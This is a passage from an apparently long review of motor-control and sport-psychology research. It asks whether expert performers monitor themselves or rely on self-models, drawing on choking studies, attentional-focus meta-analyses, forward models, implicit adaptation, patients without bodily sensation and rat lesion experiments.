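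The second experiment compared ten novice footballers, who averaged about one year of organised play, with ten experienced players, who averaged about thirteen. All were right-footed students, and they dribbled a ball around six cones as fast as they could. In the distraction condition they listened for the word "thorn". In the skill-focused condition they heard an occasional tone and had to name the side of the foot that had just touched the ball. The table gives their average times in seconds.

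| Group and foot | Practice | Attention to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, right foot | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novices, left foot | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |
| Experienced players, right foot | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced players, left foot | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |

Attending to the foot made the experienced players about a second and a half slower than in practice when they used the right foot, and almost a second faster when they used the left. Whether monitoring helped or hurt apparently depended on how well they had learned the particular movement, rather than on their general expertise. A tennis player might likewise benefit from monitoring her weak backhand but play her forehand best without monitoring it.

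Other skills show a similar pattern. Gray (2011), reviewing research that includes his own work on baseball, reports that experts do worse when they judge something about their own movement, such as the speed of the bat, while less skilled players do worse when they attend to irrelevant sounds. He studied batting in a simulator, which let him control what the batter saw while he measured the batter's movements (ASU News, *To hit or not be hit, that is the question*). In both conditions of Beilock and Gray (2012), *From attentional control to attentional spillover*, golfers heard a sound during the stroke. They judged either its frequency or whether it came nearer the start or the end of that part of the swing. Experts putted least accurately when the question was about the swing.

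These experiments show that one kind of monitoring harms well-practised movements, but not that experts normally perform without monitoring. The golfers had to announce the end of the follow-through, when the ball had already left the club. Golfers have little reason to track that moment, so the task may have distracted them from something useful that they normally monitor, such as the pace of the stroke.

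Good performance under distraction doesn't rule out monitoring either. A putt took about ten seconds from first assessment to finish, and a half-second tone played about once every two seconds, so golfers had time to attend to the stroke between tones. Those who missed more target tones also tended to putt less accurately. Beilock and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply have been worse at both tasks, but they favour the interpretation that golfers varied in how much attention they gave to putting. If so, some experienced golfers were attending to their putting even in the condition designed to distract them. The experiments do establish that a practised putt doesn't need continuous attention.

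### Choking under pressure

Psychologists call it choking when an athlete performs worse because the occasion matters. In the most influential explanations, self-monitoring causes choking. In Baumeister's 1984 theory, pressure makes the performer more self-conscious and more aware that she must execute the movement correctly. She tries to control her muscles consciously but lacks the conscious knowledge to do so, and her performance suffers.

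Masters proposed a different mechanism in 1992, which he calls reinvestment. He argued that a performer under pressure goes back to the explicit rules she used as a learner. As Beilock and colleagues explain his view, this breaks a smooth movement into separate units. The performer has to start each unit individually, which slows her down and creates a chance of error at every transition between units. Masters inferred that people who learn a skill while distracted should choke less, because they never acquire the rules.

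Some experimental evidence supports blaming self-focus for poor performance. Human Kinetics' *Pressure for flawless performance creates distractions* reports that batters did worse when Gray offered them $20 for increasing their hits by 15 per cent. It also reports that batters focused more on themselves during slumps, but notes that this could be either the cause of a slump or a response to it.

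Beilock and Carr tried to separate the explanations through training. Discover's *Why We Crack Under Pressure* describes how they taught golf to 54 people in three groups, one training normally, one while listening for a word, and one on camera. Only the group trained on camera later putted as well under pressure as without it. Beilock concluded that this group had got used to self-consciousness. The result counts against the idea that pressure harms performance mainly by distracting people, because practising with a distraction should then have helped. It also does not confirm Masters's prediction, although listening for a single word may have left the learners free to acquire the rules anyway.

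Distraction remains a serious rival to self-focus as an explanation of choking. On this account, worries about the situation take up working memory that the performer needs to control the task. DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) note that there is evidence for this too, and that the support for self-focus comes primarily from skills that have become procedural, such as golf putting. The self-focus account implies that an expert normally performs well because she leaves her movements alone, while the distraction account implies that she does so partly because she is using attention that worry would take away.

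Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain argue that the experiments give no direct support to the central claims of the self-focus theories, that some results are inconsistent, and that laboratory conditions differ too much from competition. They add that interview studies of choking have produced contrary results, and that neither account explains why only some performers choke, and only on some occasions. Even if Baumeister and Masters are right, experts do sometimes monitor themselves, but it doesn't help them.

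### Attention to the body and attention to its effects

Related research compares attending to the movements of one's body, such as the arms during a golf swing (an internal focus), with attending to the intended effect of those movements (an external focus). In 1998 Wulf and colleagues reported that people learned to use a ski simulator better when they attended to its wheels than when they attended to their feet. Dozens of studies followed, and coaches in golf, tennis and baseball now recommend an external focus.

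Many people cite this research as evidence that attention to oneself harms skill. But an external focus can also be a form of self-monitoring, since a player who watches where her shots land is watching the results of her own actions. Researchers also sometimes differ on what counts as an internal or external focus. Beilock and colleagues liken their skill-focused condition to an internal focus, but their golfers attended to the club, which others give as an example of an external focus. *Effects of focus of attention on baseball batting performance* (2007) tested the possibilities separately by directing batters' attention to their hands, the bat, the ball leaving the bat, or irrelevant tones. Highly skilled players batted best when they attended to the ball leaving the bat. Since that is a consequence of their own swing, it is hard to say they were not monitoring at all.

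Until recently the literature as a whole seemed to favour an external focus. In *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning*, Chua and colleagues (2021) combined one set of 73 studies with 1,824 participants and another of 40 studies with 1,274. They estimated a benefit of 0.26 standard deviations for immediate performance and 0.58 for learning. They also concluded that unpublished results could not explain the benefit away. They assumed that all results except significant ones in favour of an external focus were equally likely to go unpublished, and the average of those other results was still positive.

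McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, questioned that assumption. If researchers are more willing to publish results that are nearly significant, or that at least point in the expected direction, the average of the remaining published results is also too high. McKay and colleagues fitted 36 statistical models to the same data, with different assumptions about which results go unpublished, and gave more weight to the models that fitted better. The estimated benefit fell to 0.01 standard deviations for performance (95 per cent credible interval 0 to 0.17) and to 0.15 for tests of how much people retained after learning.

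The corrected estimate for performance is more secure than the one for retention. The performance data favoured the hypothesis of no average effect by more than five to one, while the retention data favoured it by only about 1.3 to one. The interval for retention ran from −0.17 to 0.74, so a benefit for learning remains possible.

An average near zero may also hide large differences between situations. McKay and colleagues estimate that the true effect on performance varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.40. If these effects follow a normal distribution, the focus of attention changes performance by more than 0.4 standard deviations in about a third of cases. They suggest that an internal focus may be better in nearly as many situations as an external one, but they cannot rule out that the variation comes from flaws in the studies.

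It is also uncertain whether participants followed their instructions. *Manipulation checks in focus of attention research* (2025) examined 78 protocols and found that 53 per cent had no check that people had adopted the instructed focus. The experiments by Beilock and colleagues are stronger here, because the golfers had to say "stop" and forgot in only about 3 per cent of putts. Their results also do not depend on the average benefit of an external focus, since the experiments compared attention to the skill with distraction from it. But they tested only 21 golfers and 20 footballers, and McKay and colleagues describe extensive reporting bias in neighbouring research on motor learning. The direction of the skill-focus effect is therefore more credible than its exact size.

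Since the reanalysis, Zang, Guo and Wang (2025) have published *The farther, the better*, a meta-analysis of whether it helps to attend to something further from the body. Chua and colleagues had estimated a benefit of 0.22 standard deviations for greater distance, but McKay and colleagues' correction reduced this to −0.01. For now, the general claim that attending to one's own body makes performance worse has little support, although some forms of such attention clearly can.

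### What brain activity can show

With brain imaging, researchers can study absorbed performance without asking the performer to attend to anything or to remember it later. Goldberg, Harel and Malach (2006), Limb and Braun (2008), and Rosen and colleagues (2024), who studied jazz improvisation, all found reduced activity in frontal areas associated with the self, which fits the reports of flow. If an area is active when people reflect on themselves and less active when a musician improvises, the musician may well be reflecting on herself less.

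Lower frontal activity is much weaker evidence that a musician lacks a self-model. Frontal areas contribute to many kinds of thinking, so a drop in activity could mean less planning or less effort. A practised brain may also do the same work with less activity. Much of a musician's information about herself, such as how far her fingers stretch, could lie in the connections between neurons in other areas, where it would guide her movements without any increase in frontal activity. Imaging of this kind therefore supports at most the claim that she reflects less.

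### Evidence that experts do monitor themselves

The philosopher Barbara Montero rejects the idea that expert performance is thoughtless. She argues that reflection and awareness of the body do not typically harm expert dancers' performance, and that the best performances often coincide with thought. As Gallagher and Varga quote her, thought includes planning, predicting, deliberating, monitoring one's actions, trying, and acting for a reason. A tennis player who tries hard and has a reason for playing a lob would therefore count as thinking even if she did not monitor herself. Only monitoring and awareness of the body bear on the premise, and for these Montero cites interview-based studies of athletes who performed better when they monitored themselves in more detail. Such studies can show that monitoring and good performance go together, but not that one causes the other.

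Toner and Moran (2016), in *On the importance of critical thinking*, defend the narrower claim that elite athletes need to alternate between internal and external focus to keep improving. Wulf had argued, in reply to an earlier paper of theirs, that they misunderstood the research on attention. Their claim is mainly about improvement, and a player could monitor her serve closely while rebuilding it in training and then not monitor it during a match. But improving and performing are hard to separate, because athletes go on trying to improve during competition, as Terrien and colleagues point out. Terrien and colleagues also summarise the argument that too much automaticity causes slips and makes athletes less able to respond to changing demands.

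The most developed alternative to Fitts and Posner's account is Mesh, the theory of Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain. They accept that automatic control takes over much of the work as a skill develops, but argue that cognitive control still contributes substantially at advanced levels. Broadly, cognitive control handles strategy while automatic processes handle execution. A cricket batter facing a ball at 140 kilometres an hour has to react so quickly that the stroke resembles a reflex, but where he aims depends on the state of the game.

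This example alone does not refute Sangakkara's account. The batter's awareness of the fielders is awareness of his surroundings, not of himself. To choose a stroke, he also needs to know which strokes he can play, but he can use this knowledge of his abilities without watching himself. He could therefore attend entirely to strategy while his arms and feet ran on automatic pilot.

But Christensen and colleagues also claim that an expert's attention can shift very quickly between levels, from strategy down to fine details of movement, so that the expert can make small adjustments at each. If so, an experiment that fixes an expert's attention on one detail would disrupt performance by preventing these shifts, even though self-monitoring is normally useful. This explanation would reconcile Mesh with the results for golf and football, but it needs to be tested by letting experts choose when and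 what to monitor.

Christensen and Bicknell (2022), in *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning*, looked for such control in mountain biking. Bicknell, a highly experienced rider, taught Christensen, who had ridden mountain bikes for several years but still had a beginner's technique. During the study, Christensen changed both his technique and his bicycle, and then had to ride over logs and up and down rocky slopes. They report that he worked out new strategies while riding, monitored how well they were working, and modified or abandoned some partway through. They argue that these adjustments were too large for automatic mechanisms and too fast for deliberate reasoning as psychologists usually understand it.

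The study is a detailed record of self-monitoring during action, but it provides little evidence about experts. Its only rider was a learner, for whom Fitts and Posner would also expect conscious control, and he had helped develop the theory. The most useful observation may be that Christensen understood a key technique in the abstract and believed he was carrying it out when he was not, so Bicknell had to correct him. A rider's sincere report of what his body is doing can therefore be wrong, and the same error could occur in any study that relies on such reports.

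Terrien and colleagues studied two undoubted experts, members of the French national windsurfing team aged 27 and 31, whom they call Luca and Adam. The men sailed alongside other riders in a speed test that lasted 2 minutes 40 seconds. They wore helmet cameras and spoke their thoughts aloud when this did not interfere with their sailing. Two to four hours later, each watched the recordings with a researcher and described, moment by moment, what he had been doing, feeling and expecting.

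Both men reported monitoring themselves a great deal. Adam described an uneven pull on his two hands and the effort of holding a sail that was almost too powerful. He judged that he could bear it and did not need to adjust the sail. Luca compared his speed with that of the riders around him and said aloud, "Pretty slow so far". On another occasion, a rider said he felt "light on the arms".

The comments that the riders made on the water are the best evidence, because they do not depend on memory. The interviews are less reliable, because video can show riders things they may not have noticed at the time, even as it helps them remember, and a question such as "what are you focused on?" prompts them to name something. Terrien and colleagues tried to limit such reconstruction by keeping the riders to descriptions of particular moments. But they also assumed that a silent awareness of oneself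 accompanies all conscious experience, so their method could hardly have shown that it was absent. A speed test in training, with instructions to think aloud, may also encourage more monitoring than a race would. Still, Luca and Adam sailed at an elite level while attending to their own performance and describing it aloud, which is enough to refute the claim that experts never monitor themselves.

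Some of the disagreement may come from the pace of the activities that each side studies. A windsurfer hit by a gust has several seconds to notice the strain in his arms and decide what to do. A cricket ball bowled at 140 kilometres an hour reaches the batter in about half a second, so he has little time to observe himself before he plays. The claim that experts do not explicitly monitor themselves is therefore most plausible for single, fast, well-practised movements, such as the return of a serve in tennis. It is much less plausible for a whole match, because the player has time between points to notice that she is tired or hitting late. Even for the return, the evidence is about monitoring that she could report, and her nervous system may detect errors in the movement without her being aware of them.

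## Looking for monitoring that performers cannot report

A tennis player who notices nothing about her return of serve may still be correcting it. Experimenters look for such corrections by comparing a person's report of a movement with the movement itself. Often they alter what the person sees so that it conflicts with what the hand feels, then check which source the report reflects and which guides the movement.

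Logan and Crump applied this method to typing in 2010. They hid some of the typists' errors on the screen, inserted others that the typists had not made, and compared the typists' reports with the timing of their keystrokes. If a typist blames herself for an inserted error while her fingers keep their normal rhythm, her report depends on the screen. If her fingers slow down after a hidden error that she denies making, some process has registered what they did. Finding both patterns would separate explicit self-monitoring from unreported monitoring within a single skill.

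### Corrections that people do not notice

In *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects* (Fourneret and Jeannerod, 1998), thirteen people used a stylus to draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed a computer-generated line in its place. On some trials the computer tilted this line left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees, and people consistently moved the hand the other way so that the line they saw ran straight.

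After each trial, participants had to say in which direction their hand had moved, and they grossly underestimated how far it had strayed. Only four of the thirteen gave answers in the correct direction. Participants also did poorly in a second session, where they showed the perceived direction by drawing a line with their eyes closed, so difficulty in putting a movement into words can't explain the result.

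The experiment shows that people can correct a movement without knowing how they are moving. It is weaker evidence that they track the hand itself. A person could follow the rule "if the line drifts right, push left" using only what she sees, much as a driver can keep a car in its lane without knowing the angle of the wheels. Responding to errors in the result of her action counts as unreported monitoring as defined earlier, but it might require very little information about her arm.

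People can also become aware of a change only after they have begun to correct for it. Castiello and colleagues reported in 1991 that when a target suddenly jumped, people noticed the jump about 300 milliseconds after their hand had begun to adjust. In a stroke lasting half a second, that delay would leave the player little time to use what she has noticed.

A later experiment suggests that people have more access to such errors than their answers imply. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) asked 31 people in a brain scanner to steer a cursor to a target with a joystick, in movements of about two seconds. On 79 per cent of trials, the computer rotated the cursor's path, by about 20 degrees on average. After each movement, people said whether the computer had deflected the cursor and rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to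 5. They reported 67 per cent of the deflections, but the cursor reached the target whether or not they reported the deflection.

On the missed trials, people were less confident in their answer "no deflection" when the cursor had strayed further. Pereira and colleagues also calculated how much of the information behind each answer was used in the confidence rating. On a scale where 1 means all of it, "no" answers scored 0.96 and "yes" answers scored 0.99, so people who denied a deflection were still judging their own performance sensibly.

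Whether this counts as unreported monitoring depends on what counts as a report. A confidence rating is also a report, and the participants were cautious about answering "yes", so they may have faintly suspected some of the deflections they missed. An athlete who says she noticed nothing might also give a more informative answer to a different question. The experiment supports the idea that people track these errors and casts doubt on the idea that they have no access to them.

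The experiment also suggests that people used more than the sight of the cursor to detect deflections. Pereira and colleagues calculated that a person relying only on the cursor's largest error could have detected 42 per cent of deflections, compared with the 67 per cent that people did detect at the same rate of false alarms. The extra information may have come from the hand's position or from the commands sent to the hand, but the experiment did not identify the source.

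### Brain responses to errors

Researchers can look for error detection without asking for a report by recording brain activity. When people make mistakes in fast tasks, electrodes on the scalp pick up a voltage change called the error negativity, which researchers often take as a sign that the brain is monitoring its responses. But Allain, Hasbroucq and colleagues (2004), in *Response monitoring without sensory feedback*, point out that a similar wave appears on trials with no error at all. The wave may therefore reflect a check that the brain makes on every response. If so, a wave after an unnoticed mistake would show that the brain checked the response, but not that it classed the response as wrong.

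In the joystick experiment, activity in a broad network that included motor areas and the front of the prefrontal cortex increased with the size of the cursor error but did not track the person's confidence. However, the analysis estimated this relation across all movements, so it does not isolate the errors that people missed. A larger error also requires a larger correction, which could by itself raise activity in the motor areas. The brain responses are therefore weaker evidence of unreported monitoring than the corrections and confidence ratings.

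### How a forward model works

Many neuroscientists explain fast corrections by a forward model, a mechanism that predicts the sensory result of an agent's own motor command. Kawato and Cortese, in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, describe it as a network that simulates the body in the same direction as the body itself works, from command to movement. It would operate in five steps:

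1. The brain sends a command to the muscles.
2. It also sends a copy of the command, known as an efference copy, to the forward model.
3. The forward model predicts the feedback that the movement should produce, such as the sight and feel of the arm in a new position.
4. When the actual feedback arrives, the brain compares it with the prediction.
5. The difference serves to correct the movement or to improve later ones.

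Prediction is useful because feedback arrives late. Suppose a hand moves at two metres per second and information about its position takes a tenth of a second to reach the brain. By then the hand is 20 centimetres further on. Late feedback also causes overcorrection. If the hand is three centimetres too far left, the brain sends a command to move it three centimetres right. The next feedback still reflects the old position, so the brain repeats the command and the hand ends up too far right. With a forward model, the brain can allow for the first correction before feedback reflects its effects.

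A forward model is also easy to train, because the feedback that follows each movement is what the model should have predicted. An inverse model works in the other direction, finding the command that will produce a desired movement. Kawato and Cortese explain that it is harder to train because the brain has no ideal command to copy. In their solution, called feedback-error learning, the brain uses the corrections it makes during a movement as approximate error signals. If a player repeatedly has to pull her racket to the left in mid-swing, her initial command for that stroke shifts to the left.

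### Updating a model or updating the policy

An inverse model turns a goal into a command, so it is a policy for movement. If errors can train it directly, people might adapt without using a forward model. Much of the research on this question concerns implicit adaptation, the gradual change in people's movements that they neither intend nor notice. On the prevailing theory, an error changes the forward model, which the brain then uses to plan. Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021), in *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, argue instead that the error changes the policy directly.

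The two accounts are hard to tell apart in ordinary experiments because both lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a computer rotates a cursor's path so that it ends five degrees to the right of the target. A learner with a forward model revises her prediction of where a straight-ahead command will send the cursor, and so picks a command further left. A learner who updates her policy directly shifts her response to that target to the left without revising a prediction.

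A mirror reversal can distinguish a policy that corrects itself directly from a learner that uses a forward model. The cursor moves left when the hand moves right, and vice versa. If the hand goes two degrees to the left of a target straight ahead, the cursor appears two degrees to its right. A policy that corrects itself by the old rule shifts the hand further left, perhaps to three degrees, which increases the cursor error to three degrees. A learner whose forward model had registered the reversal would expect a leftward command to send the cursor right, so it would move the hand right. A forward model that learned the reversal badly could also lead to errors, but in a different pattern.

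Hadjiosif and colleagues found that implicit adaptation under mirror reversal made errors larger. An earlier version of their paper, *Implicit adaptation is driven by direct policy updates rather than forward-model-based learning* (2020), reports that people's behaviour was consistent with direct policy learning but not with learning through a forward model. *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal is in the correct coordinate system* describes an experiment that isolated implicit adaptation and found that it still went in the wrong direction. This is evidence against the possibility that conscious strategies had interfered with implicit learning and pushed it the wrong way.

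This evidence covers only how people learn from errors, not the other uses of forward models. Hadjiosif and colleagues accept that the brain uses forward models to keep track of the state of the body, but they find no definitive proof that it uses them to plan movements. So a forward model could estimate where the arm is throughout a tennis stroke, while errors adjust the player's policy through a different mechanism.

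Prediction might also supply the error that changes the policy. Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, had people push sideways on a fixed handle to move a cursor. The cursor followed a set path rotated away from the target, and people were told to ignore it and aim at the target. They adapted anyway. Because the hand never moved, the sense of where it had gone could not have revealed the discrepancy. Szarka and colleagues take the result as evidence for a prediction derived from the motor command. However, the gap between cursor and target might have been enough to drive adaptation, and a policy could respond to that gap without a prediction.

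### Acting without touch or a sense of position

If skilled movement depends on unreported tracking of the body, people who lack the usual source of information about their limbs should have to find another source or watch themselves deliberately. Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021) compared two such people in *The role of somatosensation in automatic visuo-motor control*. IW, a man of 66, lost his sense of touch and of limb position below the neck at 19, probably through an immune reaction to an infection. KS, a woman of 40, was born without any of the nerve fibres that carry bodily sensation. Both can move their muscles and see their limbs. IW says that all his movements need conscious control, whereas KS wipes her mouth or drives her powered wheelchair quickly and with little apparent effort.

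To measure automaticity, Miall and colleagues had IW and KS each write and draw on a tablet, first normally and then while repeating an audiobook aloud. A well-learned movement should survive the distraction or even improve, as in the golf and football experiments. Two groups of seven people, one matched in age to IW and one to KS, did the same tasks. In another test, participants traced shapes that they could see only in a mirror. IW and KS repeated this test after practising on other shapes for about ten minutes.

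| Test | IW | KS |
|---|---|---|
| Writing while repeating an audiobook | Slower for signature, name and phrase | Faster for signature and name |
| Average error in first mirror tracing (matched group in brackets) | 0.40 cm (0.45 cm) | 0.74 cm (0.31 cm) |
| Time on the three hardest shapes after practice | 98% of the earlier time | 38% of the earlier time |
| Error on those shapes after practice | 60% of the earlier error | 42% of the earlier error |

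The writing results suggest that KS signs her name partly automatically and that IW does not. Everyone wrote first without the audiobook, so some of KS's gain could be practice, but practice would not explain why IW got slower. The drawing results are less clear. KS and IW both drew circles more slowly with the audiobook, although circles should be the most automatic shape, and both stayed accurate on stars. Nobody measured how well they repeated the audiobook, so they may have neglected it when drawing became difficult.

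Miall and colleagues suggest that KS developed "visual proprioception", in which sight guides her limbs without passing through conscious perception, as the sense of limb position does in other people. This would explain why the mirror confused her so badly at first. IW, who controls movement through attention and deliberate planning, had no such automatic link for the mirror to disrupt. Miall and colleagues attribute KS's rapid improvement to recalibration, but implicit adaptation tends to make mirror errors worse, so she may instead have used a conscious strategy or learned a new mapping.

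Automatic control of this kind could also work without a representation of the body, if sight simply triggered adjustments to movement. Miall and colleagues raise this possibility and cite a companion experiment against it. KS's spoken responses are faster when things appear close to her hands, provided she can see her hands. A direct link from sight to hand movement would not produce this effect, because she answers with her voice. The effect suggests that she has information about where her hands are and uses it for more than moving them.

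The comparison covers only two people, who differ in age, type of nerve damage and, most importantly, when they lost sensation. IW had also tried mirror tracing more than 15 years earlier. Still, the two cases fit the idea that people can act without monitoring themselves only if something else keeps track of their limbs. KS appears to have a substitute for the missing sense, and some of her movements are automatic, whereas IW lacks a substitute and monitors himself explicitly.

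### Strict and lenient criteria for a self-model

Whether any of these mechanisms is a self-model depends on the criterion. On a lenient criterion, a mechanism counts if it carries information about the agent that the agent can use. On a strict one, it must represent that information as being about the agent itself. Suppose a player watches an old recording of herself repeatedly hitting late, but does not recognise herself. She learns something about herself without realising that it is about her.

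The forward model easily meets the lenient criterion because it contains information about the agent's body. Golub, Yu and Chase, in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, describe an internal model as the brain's prior beliefs about how a limb responds to commands. The forward model does not clearly meet the strict criterion, because a prediction of how an object will respond to a command need not include the fact that the object is one's own arm. Kawato and Cortese apply the same definition to a robotic manipulator as to a human body, and people also seem to acquire internal models of new tools.

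Higher-order theories of consciousness give an idea of what would satisfy the strict criterion. In these theories, a state becomes conscious when the agent has a further state about it. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* summarises this as knowing that one knows, and gives the example of someone who represents that she herself is seeing red. By contrast, even a simple machine that detects red light has a first-order state.

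Some implicit learning seems to fall between the two criteria, because it depends on whether people attribute an error to themselves or to the world. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, rotated a cursor by half a degree more on each trial, up to 70 degrees, and later reduced the rotation to 25. They did not show the cursor until 1.5 seconds after each movement, a delay that almost abolishes the familiar kind of implicit adaptation. Three times, they removed the cursor and told people to reach straight for the target, but people still reached 10 to 14 degrees to one side.

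Wang and colleagues suspected that people had mistaken part of the rotation for a bias in their own movements, and so kept compensating for it. They tested this by telling one new group in advance about the rotation and telling another that people's movements tend to drift when they cannot see their hands. Compared with the first experiment, the leftover error was 6.4 degrees smaller in the group that expected a rotation and 9.2 degrees larger in the group that expected to drift. Habit or reward would not predict this difference, because the two groups had similar training and success. The result suggests that people distinguish errors they caused from errors caused by something external, even when they do not notice the effect on their aim. A forward model does not need to make this distinction. However, the instructions were explicit, so people may have relied partly on conscious beliefs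 about themselves to make it.

The strict criterion might also be met without awareness, if the brain unconsciously learns to redescribe its own activity, as the psychologists Cleeremans and Timmermans hold. This idea is part of Cleeremans's radical plasticity thesis. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* explains that the brain, in this account, forms representations of the world and then metarepresentations, which inform the agent about its own internal state. Cleeremans defines consciousness as "the brain's theory about itself", learned through experience of the world and of itself. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux makes a similar claim. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* (2026), a review of his book, quotes him as saying that the higher-order state that makes an experience conscious is not itself consciously experienced. The reviewer objects that if consciousness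 is only redescription, it could be part of ordinary cognition and need no separate realm.

That objection concerns consciousness and does not affect the point about self-models. If Cleeremans and Timmermans are right, a player's failure to report any monitoring would not show that she lacks a self-model, even in the strict sense. But their view is a theory of how experience arises, and none of the movement experiments shows that such redescription guides a stroke. The confidence ratings in the joystick experiment come closest because they reflect people's judgements of their own performance, but people gave them after the movement ended.

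| Mechanism | Information it holds | Lenient criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a visible line back on course | Where the line is | Doubtful | No |
| Policy adjusted directly by errors | Which commands suit this body | Yes, but only within the commands | No |
| Forward model | What feedback a command will produce | Yes | Not by itself |
| Sorting errors into one's own and the world's | How much of an error the agent caused | Yes | Arguably |
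| Learned redescription of brain activity | Which states the brain is in | Yes | Yes, if the theory is right |

This report has used the lenient definition of a self-model from the start. By that definition, a lack of explicit self-monitoring in ordinary human movement does not imply the lack of a self-model. People adjust their reaches without knowing how they are moving, and even critics of forward-model learning accept that the brain predicts the state of the body. Few of these participants were experts at their task, but reaching is among the most practised skills anyone has, and nothing suggests that a tennis player's nervous system stops tracking her arm when she becomes good.

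Under the strict criterion, the absorbed player may act without a self-model, and Dreyfus's description of her would be correct. But anyone who defends the inference with this criterion must also apply it to the conclusion, which then means only that adaptive control does not require an agent to represent itself as itself. An engineer can no longer infer from it whether a robot can do without information about its own arm.

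## Separating what training stores from what runs during performance

If the offline-training reply is right, years of practice have already fitted a tennis player's strokes to her body. The alternative is that her nervous system computes each stroke as it happens. Both would look the same to a spectator, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by giving people too little time to compute a response, and by damaging animals' brains before or after the animals learn a skill.

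### How practice could replace computation with retrieval

Psychologists agree that practice makes people faster and more accurate, but they disagree about why. Some theories attribute more of the gain to the same mental processes becoming more efficient, and others to a change of process, such as switching from computing an answer to retrieving it from memory (UC Irvine, *Phases of Learning*, 2017).

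Gordon Logan's 1988 instance theory explains skill through memory retrieval. Each time a person solves a problem, she stores a separate memory, or instance, of the problem and its answer. When the problem comes up again, she starts computing the answer and retrieving it at the same time, and responds with whichever finishes first. Practice adds memories, which makes it more likely that one of them will come back quickly, but it doesn't speed up the computation.

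Suppose that computing an answer takes 700 milliseconds, and that retrieving any one memory takes either 400 or 800 milliseconds with equal probability. With *n* memories, the average response time is 400 + 300 × (½)ⁿ milliseconds. It falls from 700 with no memories to 550 with one, 475 with two and 409 with five. The first few repetitions therefore help far more than later ones, as they usually do when people learn a skill.

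In John Anderson's 1982 theory, practice compiles instructions into rules. A beginner keeps an instruction in mind and interprets it step by step. With practice, she acquires if–then rules that link a condition directly to an action, such as "if the opponent is at the net and the ball is low, then lob". Rules that always follow one another merge into a single rule. Unlike a stored instance, a rule also applies to new situations that meet its condition.

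In *The multiple effects of practice*, Haith and Krakauer (2018) borrow the term "caching" from computing, where it means storing the result of a frequent computation for reuse. They argue that caching explains why practised behaviour is fast, takes little mental effort and becomes habitual. Looking up a stored result is quicker and easier than computing it again, but it returns the old result even when a new computation would give a different one.

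This last property matters most for the offline-training reply. If a player's brain once computed a swing from the weight of her racket and the strength of her shoulder, the cached swing fits both. But it need not include a record of how it depended on them, so it would stay the same after she strained the shoulder. Caching can explain how a performer plays without a self-model in familiar conditions, but it also predicts that she will play badly when her body changes.

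Caching may not be a precise theory. Epistemology & Cognition Lab's *How can caching explain automaticity?* raises the question of whether it is only a metaphor or a computational model with testable predictions. If a cache stores direct links between inputs and outputs, it should be of little use in tennis, where no two serves are identical, unless the player's brain treats similar serves as the same. The theory would then have to specify which differences the brain ignores.

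### Stored responses under time pressure

In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) tested whether a stored response persists after it has become wrong. For four days, people practised giving a particular response to each of four stimuli. Their timing became more consistent and they made slightly fewer errors. The experimenters then swapped the correct responses for two of the stimuli and had people learn the new arrangement.

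People could give the new responses when they had plenty of time, so an ordinary test might have suggested that they had no habit. The experimenters therefore varied how long people had to prepare. The old, wrong response appeared most often when people had to respond between 300 and 600 milliseconds after seeing the stimulus, and it was more common in people who had practised for 20 days.

Practice had evidently added a stored response without removing the ability to compute a new one. The stored response was ready first, and a slower, goal-directed process replaced it if there was time. A cricket batter facing a fast ball has about half a second, which is within the period when habits showed most strongly. The comparison is loose, because the experiment used simple responses to a few stimuli and a batter has to aim a moving bat. But it gives a reason to expect that an expert whose circumstances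 have changed will make errors from old habits mainly in her fastest actions.

A well-practised reach can be rigid even without a strict time limit. *Transition from predictable to variable motor cortex and striatal ensemble patterning* describes animals that had learned to reach for a food pellet. When the researchers moved the pellet, the animals did not adapt within a session and needed several days to establish a new reach.

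However, Du, Krakauer and Haith argue that only particular components of a skill become habitual, which makes those components faster but less flexible. Their example is a person who keeps pressing the wrong key on a foreign keyboard. The typist still composes new sentences, and only the link between a letter and a finger movement has become fixed. Similarly, a tennis player could choose each shot anew while changing her grip by stored routine. The offline-training reply could therefore be true of her grip changes but not of her choice of shot.

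### Lesions before and after learning

Experiments on animals can separate training from performance more directly. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) destroyed the motor cortex of some rats before training and of others after it. Scientists had widely regarded this area of the brain's outer layer as the source of learned movements. To earn a reward, a rat had to press a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart. Over thousands of attempts, each intact rat developed its own sequence of movements to fill the interval.

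Slides by Ölveczky (2015), *neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution*, report that only one of 11 rats that had learned the task showed a significant effect of the lesions. The others performed much as before, and Kawai and colleagues report that the movements kept their old individual form from the first day of renewed training. Another 11 rats, with lesions made before training, could not learn the task, while 15 intact rats served as the comparison. Ölveczky, who led the research, had assumed the opposite, according to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015). He and his colleagues now think that the motor cortex "tutors" deeper parts of the brain, which then run the skill alone.

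A later experiment traced the route of this tutoring. The striatum, which is important for learned movements, receives signals from both the motor cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) silenced each set of connections separately. Without input from the motor cortex, untrained rats could not learn the skill, but trained rats performed it normally. Without input from the thalamus, trained rats lost their learned movements, went back to the lever-pressing typical of their species and could not relearn the task.

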